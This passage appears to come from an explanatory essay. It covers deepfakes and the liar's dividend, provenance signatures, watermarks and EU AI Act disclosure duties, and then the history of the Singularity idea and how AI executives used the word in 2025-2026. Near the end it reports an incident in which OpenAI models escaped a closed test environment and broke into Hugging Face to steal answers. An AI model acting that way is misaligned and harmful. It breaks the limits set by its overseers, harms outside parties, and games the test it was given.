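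Claiming that the story was false worked better than silence or an apology. It was at least as effective as simply denying the scandal, but not clearly more effective. Some of the dividend may therefore come from denial itself, which was available to politicians long before deepfakes.

The effect on belief was less consistent. The first four experiments showed little sign that participants stopped believing the story. In the fifth, which used a more precise question about whether the politician had really made the remark, belief fell from 44 per cent to about 35 per cent. Trust in the media did not fall, but it had little room to, since only between 23 and 33 per cent of participants who saw no claim of fakery said they trusted the media.

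The results for video suggest that recordings still worked as a check in 2021 and 2022, before AI could generate convincing video on request. Politicians gained against video only in the later experiment, by which time the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 per cent. Schiff and colleagues note that this experiment also took place just after an election, when party feeling may have been stronger. Fact-checking may be a remedy, since it eliminated the politicians' gains in another experiment, according to *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a summary of the research.

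### Whether suspicion spreads to true material

To measure whether fakes make people doubt true material, researchers must show them both fake and genuine examples. Someone who calls every picture fake will catch all the fakes but also reject every genuine picture. In 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to call real political videos fake, without making them better at spotting manipulated ones.

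Better training can avoid this by giving people something to check instead of a general warning, which gives them a reason to doubt everything. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that well-designed lessons helped people recognise AI-generated images without making them worse at judging real ones.

People may also doubt selectively. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a tweet about a Sudanese general that contained an AI-generated recording. Only 10.3 per cent of the comments mentioned the use of AI, while 37 per cent expressed distrust of the source. Most people who rejected the post did so because it conflicted with their politics, and some believed the recording but disputed the caption. The study covers only one tweet, and people who comment may be unusually partisan.

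*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites research confirming that people still often make the opposite mistake, taking AI-generated media for human work. The evidence so far gives more support to the worry that people dismiss recordings they dislike than to Rini's prediction that they will come to distrust all recordings. But most of these studies measured reactions to a few items and could not detect a slow loss of trust over years.

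### Signatures, watermarks and labels

One response is to authenticate genuine recordings instead of trying to catch fakes. Under C2PA, a standard developed by technology and media companies, a camera computes a short code from the image data and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one pixel changes the code, so the signature no longer matches. Editing software can add its own signed entries, for example to record that the picture was cropped.

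A valid signature shows which key signed a file and that nobody has altered the file since, but someone could still have staged the scene or pointed the camera at a screen. A camera can also sign an image that doesn't qualify for a signature. In September 2025 Nikon revoked certificates after a photographer used a camera's multiple-exposure mode to get a signature for such an image. Many genuine recordings have no signature, because the camera was too old to add one or a website removed it. If the public treated every unsigned recording as fake, liars could use a missing signature to dismiss genuine evidence.

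AI companies can also watermark what their systems generate with patterns that software can detect but people don't notice. A watermark is good evidence that AI made the material, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that the material is genuine, since some generators don't add watermarks and later editing may damage them.

Visible labels show people directly that AI was used, but can make them doubt things that are true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI images, describes earlier research in which labels lowered trust even in accurate headlines. Readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. A label that specified whether AI had translated the text or made it up might do less damage.

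Labels can also make unlabelled falsehoods more believable. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people trusted the false headlines without warnings more, as if someone had checked them. Labelling only some AI images could mislead people in the same way. Labels must also be accessible. A logo on a picture doesn't help a blind person unless screen-reading software can describe it. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) compares how sighted and blind people use such indicators.

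### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires some marking and disclosure. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), these duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and that year's amendments to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, did not change their substance. The amendments did postpone one deadline for older systems.

| Main duties | Who must comply | Start date |
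|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious | Companies that supply the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic text, images, sound and video so that software can detect them | Companies that supply the system | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Disclose deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Organisations that use the system | 2 August 2026 |

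ComplianceHub.Wiki explains that the extra four months apply only to machine-readable marking, so organisations that publish deepfakes have no extra time to disclose them. Usercentrics adds that AI-assisted text is exempt from the disclosure duty if a person reviews it before publication, though for this exemption the Act also requires someone to take editorial responsibility for the text. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

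These rules will probably work best on large companies, which have money and customers to lose. They are unlikely to stop an anonymous propagandist, and the Act's duties for users of AI do not cover personal, non-professional use. In virtual worlds, the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI may matter more than the rules on recordings. A visitor who befriended a convincing AI character would have a right to know that it was AI.

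### Who controls the record

People who rely on signatures must trust whoever decides which keys are valid. If phones and browsers displayed a warning on every unsigned video, a few companies would greatly influence whose evidence the public believed. A government could press them to withdraw a newspaper's key. Some companies also certify people. World, for example, scans people's irises to establish that they are human. Sam Altman, who co-founded the company behind it, also heads OpenAI, whose products make such proof more necessary.

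If people trusted only signed footage, those with old phones or good reasons to remain anonymous would be the most likely to lose. Rini notes that videos of police violence have allowed Black Americans to confront a public that did not believe them. Without trust in unsigned footage, some witnesses would again have only their word. Technical standards have failed people in this way before. Habgood-Coote recounts that until the 1980s, manufacturers calibrated photographic film for white skin, so the faces of people with dark skin were often lost in shadow. A fairer system would let people sign recordings without revealing their names and would not treat a missing signature as evidence of fraud.

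A company that runs a virtual world has even more control over evidence. When someone attacks a person in a physical street, two strangers may film it from different angles. In a virtual street, every headset shows what the company's server sends, and the company also keeps the log. If the company altered the log, every replay from that log would show the false version.

Headsets could provide a partial check by keeping their own signed copies of what they received. Users could then prove that the company had changed the record later, but not that it had faked the event at the time, because every headset would have signed the same fake. To prove the event was faked, they would need evidence from outside the virtual world, such as testimony from the person whose avatar they thought they had seen.

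## The Singularity as a belief, a movement and a word used by the AI industry

Belief in something like the Singularity is older than any movement built on it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the repeated doubling of coal production. He later predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. The Extropians were the first to organise around such ideas, in California in the late 1980s.

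### Extropians, summits and a university

Max More and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency towards disorder, and hoped technology would overcome every limit on human life, including death. Their email list brought together several people who later shaped the debate, including Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

In 1991 an Extropian called Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky narrowed the term to people who also worked to bring the Singularity about and regarded it as a secular, non-mystical event. The same year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, hoping to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Within eight months he began to worry that a highly intelligent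 machine might not be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of making it benevolent. Singularitarianism has since come to mean the belief that the Singularity is likely and that people should act to make it go well.

The institute's first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford in 2006, with Kurzweil among the speakers. The summits also brought researchers together with investors. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met Peter Thiel through the 2010 summit. Thiel, who already gave money to the institute, became one of DeepMind's first backers. Google bought the company in 2014.

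Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis put the word to more commercial use with their Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. It taught executives and entrepreneurs about fast-improving technologies and was never an accredited university.

### Why safety researchers dropped the word

By 2012 the institute's staff preferred the term "intelligence explosion", because readers associated "singularity" with claims the staff did not defend, such as the continuation of Moore's law. At the end of that year the institute sold the summit to Singularity University and soon afterwards renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

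Newer terms let researchers disagree about one thing at a time. For example, AISafety.info lists the term "sharp left turn", which means that an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its alignment does not. Someone can worry about that without expecting machines to redesign themselves.

Researchers also had their reputations to consider. Kurzweil had called the Singularity humanity's "destiny" and traced his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang. Fisher and Severini think this apparent mysticism led others to avoid the movement's language, but they doubt that those researchers also dropped its assumptions. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. Only 31 per cent of the people approached replied, and about 68 per cent of the replies came from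 people recruited through conferences the surveyors had run. Many of these respondents may have based their dates on Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas.

This criticism of the survey is fair, but it probably explains only part of the result. Vincent Müller and Bostrom, who ran the survey, also approached the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The 29 who answered gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI, compared with 2040 for all respondents. The 71 who did not answer may have been more sceptical.

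### The comparison with religion

*When Humans & Machines Merge* (Kushner, 2009), a magazine profile of Kurzweil, quotes Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who called the Singularity "a new religion". Lanier compared it to the coming of the Messiah and added that fanatics always expect the end of time in their own lifetime. The novelist Ken MacLeod called it "the rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven.

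In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Kurzweil, Moravec and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He argued that both groups of writers are dissatisfied with the present world and the human body, and that both expect a better world that people will enter in a new form. He also thought that the promises in the popular books helped robotics researchers win prestige and funding.

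| Feature | Jewish and Christian writings about the end | Kurzweil's Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| An imminent end | God will soon bring the present age to a close | Human life as we know it ends around 2045 |
| Transformed bodies | The resurrected receive bodies that do not decay | Nanobots reverse ageing and people redesign their organs |
| Victory over death | God raises the dead | People back up their minds and can live on without their bodies |

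The last row is personal for Kurzweil. His father, a composer, died of a heart attack in 1970 at 58. Kurzweil kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, and told Kushner that he planned to use technology to bring his father back to life. Kurzweil, who would be 97 in 2045, was also taking 150 pills a day in the hope of living until machines could stop him ageing.

The comparison is weaker on judgement. In most of the ancient writings, God rewards the righteous and punishes the wicked, whereas Kurzweil offers longer life to anyone who can get the technology. The nearest equivalent is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment famous mainly as a curiosity, in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it.

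Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 study of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI doesn't support Lanier's remark about lifetimes. They found no tendency for predictors to put it just before their own expected deaths. But more than a third of the predictors put it 15 to 25 years away, whichever decade they were writing in, which is a reason to doubt the forecasts.

The anthropologist Abou Farman came to a different view of the movement after fieldwork among American immortalists, people who hope to escape death through medicine, uploading or freezing their bodies for later revival. In *On Not Dying* (2020) he treats them as products of secular culture rather than as disguised religious believers. Death is final in secular science and law, and immortalists largely accept this, so they look for a technical way to avoid it.

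Even if the religious comparison is accurate, it does not show that the belief is false. Ancient prophets warned that the sky would darken, and in the 1980s scientists warned that smoke from a nuclear war would block out the sun. Whether the scientists were right depends on how much soot burning cities would produce. Kurzweil gives much the same answer, that his forecasts come from data about computing. (When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied "Not yet".)

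The comparison is more useful as a reason to discount other people's confidence. Someone who badly wants to avoid death may find Kurzweil's case stronger than it is, so the number of believers is poor evidence that they are right. This doesn't weaken Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion, because its conclusion doesn't include eternal life and readers can check each premise.

Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues were more direct in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2012). They concluded that people who believed in the Singularity did so on faith, because the case for it met the standards of neither rigorous deduction nor ordinary empirical evidence. They added that it might still happen.

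### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, place singularitarianism in a wider family in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym covers seven movements:

- Transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings with technology, and its offshoots Extropianism and singularitarianism.
- Cosmism, which hopes to spread intelligence through space.
- Rationalism, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking.
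- Effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the distant future.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and ideas, and that they inherited from twentieth-century eugenics the ambition to improve the human species. They also argue that the hope of a utopia run by AGI now drives companies to build AGI, and that this harms badly paid data workers and people whom biased systems treat unfairly.

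There is good evidence of shared people and money, including the Extropian email list and Thiel's donations. The link with eugenics also has a factual basis, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. But a movement can abandon what its founders believed. Most transhumanists want people to choose their own enhancements, whereas many eugenicists supported forced sterilisation. A defender of the comparison could answer that free choice does not remove the problem if everyone is under pressure to choose the same "better" traits.

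Critics of the TESCREAL label object mainly to its grouping of different movements. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh complained in 2023 that it overlooked left-wing transhumanists and resembled a conspiracy theory. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), argued that it lumps together groups with different beliefs and aims. A single ideology does not explain their large disagreements very well. Yudkowsky, for example, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, while some transhumanists want companies to build it faster.

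Gebru and Torres have a better argument, which concerns testing. Engineers can test a system built for a definite purpose, such as translating between two languages, because they know what it should do. Nobody can write equivalent tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. This objection would apply to AGI regardless of who its builders' friends were, where their ideas came from, or whether they had any interest in utopia.

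### How a claim of inevitability attracts money and shapes policy

Sociologists of expectations study the effects that promises about technology have before anyone knows whether they are true. Mads Borup and colleagues reviewed the field in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). Researchers promise a result, funders pay for it and set deadlines, and competitors then feel obliged to keep up. Moore's law is a standard example. For decades chipmakers used it as a timetable as well as a forecast, and each spent what it took to keep pace because it expected its rivals to do the same.

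Expectations cannot make an impossible technology work. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, and the state of Utah set aside $5 million to develop it. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result, and Utah's cold fusion institute closed within two years.

Fisher and Severini apply similar reasoning to AGI. If enough powerful companies and governments think that it is coming whatever they do, each will try to get there first, and together they may make it inevitable. Even a weak belief may be enough. Suppose that two companies each gain 5 if both hold back and lose 2 if both build. If only one builds, it gains 4 and the other loses 10. Both do best if both hold back, but a company that thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will build does better to build too.

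In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case they were needed. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* quotes one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, as writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If Gao is right, the race continues because companies cannot rely on one another to stop. An enforceable agreement could change that, so the race would not be inevitable.

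Meanwhile, investors have been funding attempts to build AI that improves itself. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for this purpose. Jeff Dean left his post as Google's chief scientist to start Discovery Loop, which plans to automate research, beginning by improving its own AI. Google is supplying the company with money and computing power.

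Predictions also reach governments through experts. In May 2023 AI researchers and company heads signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the developers' warnings when he proposed steps towards global rules for AI. Fisher and Severini object that he presented the field as united when it is divided. They argue that long-range forecasts of AI depend on assumptions, such as that long-run trends in technology will persist, which computer scientists can judge no better than historians or philosophers.

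The sceptic Modis, who thinks technological change follows an S-curve, fitted one to internet use in 2005 and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has passed 90 per cent.

Their case for consulting more kinds of expert is persuasive, but the heavy burden of proof they place on believers applies only to those who claim to be certain. A government that saw a 10 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within ten years would have ample reason to prepare for one, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

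### The claims of 2025 and 2026

The heads of AI companies started using the word after many safety researchers had stopped. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". He touched on four of the term's five senses but did not say which of them made the takeoff a singularity. He described progress as one smooth exponential curve, called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", said humanity was past the event horizon and wrote that "the merge happens slowly".

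Altman's main point is closest to the sense of the singularity as growth. He expected each wonder to become routine, so the change would feel manageable to those living through it. In the same essay he forecast AI with original insights for 2026 and useful robots for 2027, and predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. These forecasts do not fit the sense of the singularity as a limit on prediction. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts his gradual version with an unmistakable break in Kurzweil's, but this overstates the difference because Kurzweil's curve is also smooth.

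Readers of the essay questioned its reassuring tone. James Pethokoukis, in Faster Please's *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, noted that Altman was "hardly a disinterested observer". Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thought Altman was trying to persuade people that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

Hassabis used the word on 19 May 2026 when he closed Google's annual developer conference. NDTV's *Google's AI Boss Hints Bots May Surpass Human Intelligence Soon* quotes him as saying that people would come to realise they had been "standing at the foothills of singularity". The phrase suggests that the singularity is still to come, but hours later he said that the term, as he understood it, "means the era that we're in", according to Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*.

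La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis* describes a public conversation at the conference in which Hassabis said he thought AGI was only a few years away and that nobody could predict with certainty what would follow it. He expected fast, steady improvement rather than a single day on which superintelligence arrived. He suggested testing for AGI by training a model on nothing later than 1901 and seeing whether it could make the discoveries that Einstein published in 1905.

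On 22 July Elon Musk replied to a message about recent advances in AI with "We are in the Singularity", a claim he had been making since January. A week later he added that AI was "already superhuman at many things", though that would not by itself make it superintelligent.

Altman's second statement came out on 25 July, three days after Musk's post. He said in a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and recalled that he and his colleagues used to discuss it at lunch without taking it seriously. He didn't define the word, but ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains it as a threshold at which AI can improve itself. By that definition, his claim would be about an intelligence explosion.

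| Date | Speaker | Closest sense | Whether the claim meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Altman | Growth | Not yet, since by his own account ordinary life had changed little |
| 19 May 2026 | Hassabis | Growth and a limit on prediction | No, but he was describing an approach |
| 22 July 2026 | Musk | None that he specified | Nobody can tell |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | Intelligence explosion, as reporters understood him | Not shown, because people still directed most AI research |

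Other industry leaders avoid the term. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential", which implies only growth. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived but has since dismissed talk of the Singularity as "made up", according to The Week. The two statements are consistent, because AGI could exist without leading to a Singularity.

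### The replies

Business Insider asked several researchers whether Altman was right, and Shivam summarises their answers. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, did not think the threshold had been reached and doubted that Altman thought so either. A month earlier Altman had said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. It is hard to see how a self-sustaining explosion could already have begun at a company that expects to automate part of its research in two years' time.

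Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, answered that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He is right if the word means an intelligence explosion, but in its growth sense it means sufficiently rapid progress. Even in that sense, the evidence has to measure progress itself. The time between Anthropic's leading models fell from 444 days to about 60, but companies decide what to call a new model and when to release it, so shorter gaps may not mean faster progress.

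Bostrom, who had compared the moment to crossing a black hole's horizon without noticing, saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He said current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience while they work, and compared using them to employing a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. Continual learning is therefore a development to watch for, although a company could also improve its AI quickly by training a new model every few weeks.

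The economist Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems do not want anything and that their goals come from people. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require machines to want one, because a company could tell its AI to design a better successor and give each successor the same instruction.

James Barrat, who has written about the dangers of AI for many years, was the only one to agree with Altman. He cited an incident that OpenAI had disclosed days before the podcast. During a security test, its models had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers. Barrat took this as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that the models were still pursuing a task people had set, and that OpenAI had been able to shut them down.

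Both men treated loss of control as the test of the Singularity, but none of the five senses of the term includes it. People can lose control of a simple computer virus, and they might keep control of a superintelligence, as Good hoped. The break-in was good evidence that OpenAI's security had failed and that its models were skilled and persistent, but it was little evidence about whether machines were rapidly improving machines.

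In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus sensibly tried several definitions. He wrote that people have not merged with AI, and that they can still anticipate the future and switch the systems off. He credited current systems with at most two of ten tasks that he thinks an AI as good as the best humans should manage. He also pointed out that companies which had boasted of replacing staff with AI were hiring again. This point is weaker, because AI could improve very fast inside a few laboratories for some time before employers learned to use it.

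Marcus mainly complained that none of the executives had defined the word. Some of their critics were too sure that it had only one definition. An article from the University of Sydney rejected Altman's claim because the term "has a precise meaning", which it attributed to Vinge: machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence and keeps improving itself. But Vinge used the word more broadly, since his routes to superhuman intelligence were not limited to machines.

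The argument continued on 21 November, when Fortune, which had reported Altman's essay, published the package *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) under the banner "Welcome to the Singularity". It quoted Kurzweil, who now advises a brain-computer interface company, on the merger of human and machine minds. He said that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". Altman sounded more cautious in a September interview than he had in July, saying he got nervous when he heard that people thought they had solved alignment well enough to go on training.

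A week later, the education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) argued in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that the Singularity was beginning. He listed the events of six days in November, including an Anthropic mathematician's claimed proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Two AI companies had also posted rival proofs of another long-standing conjecture five hours apart. If the proofs are correct, they are strong evidence that AI is speeding up mathematics, which supports the growth sense of the Singularity, but they are not evidence of an intelligence explosion, because proving theorems is different from building better AI.
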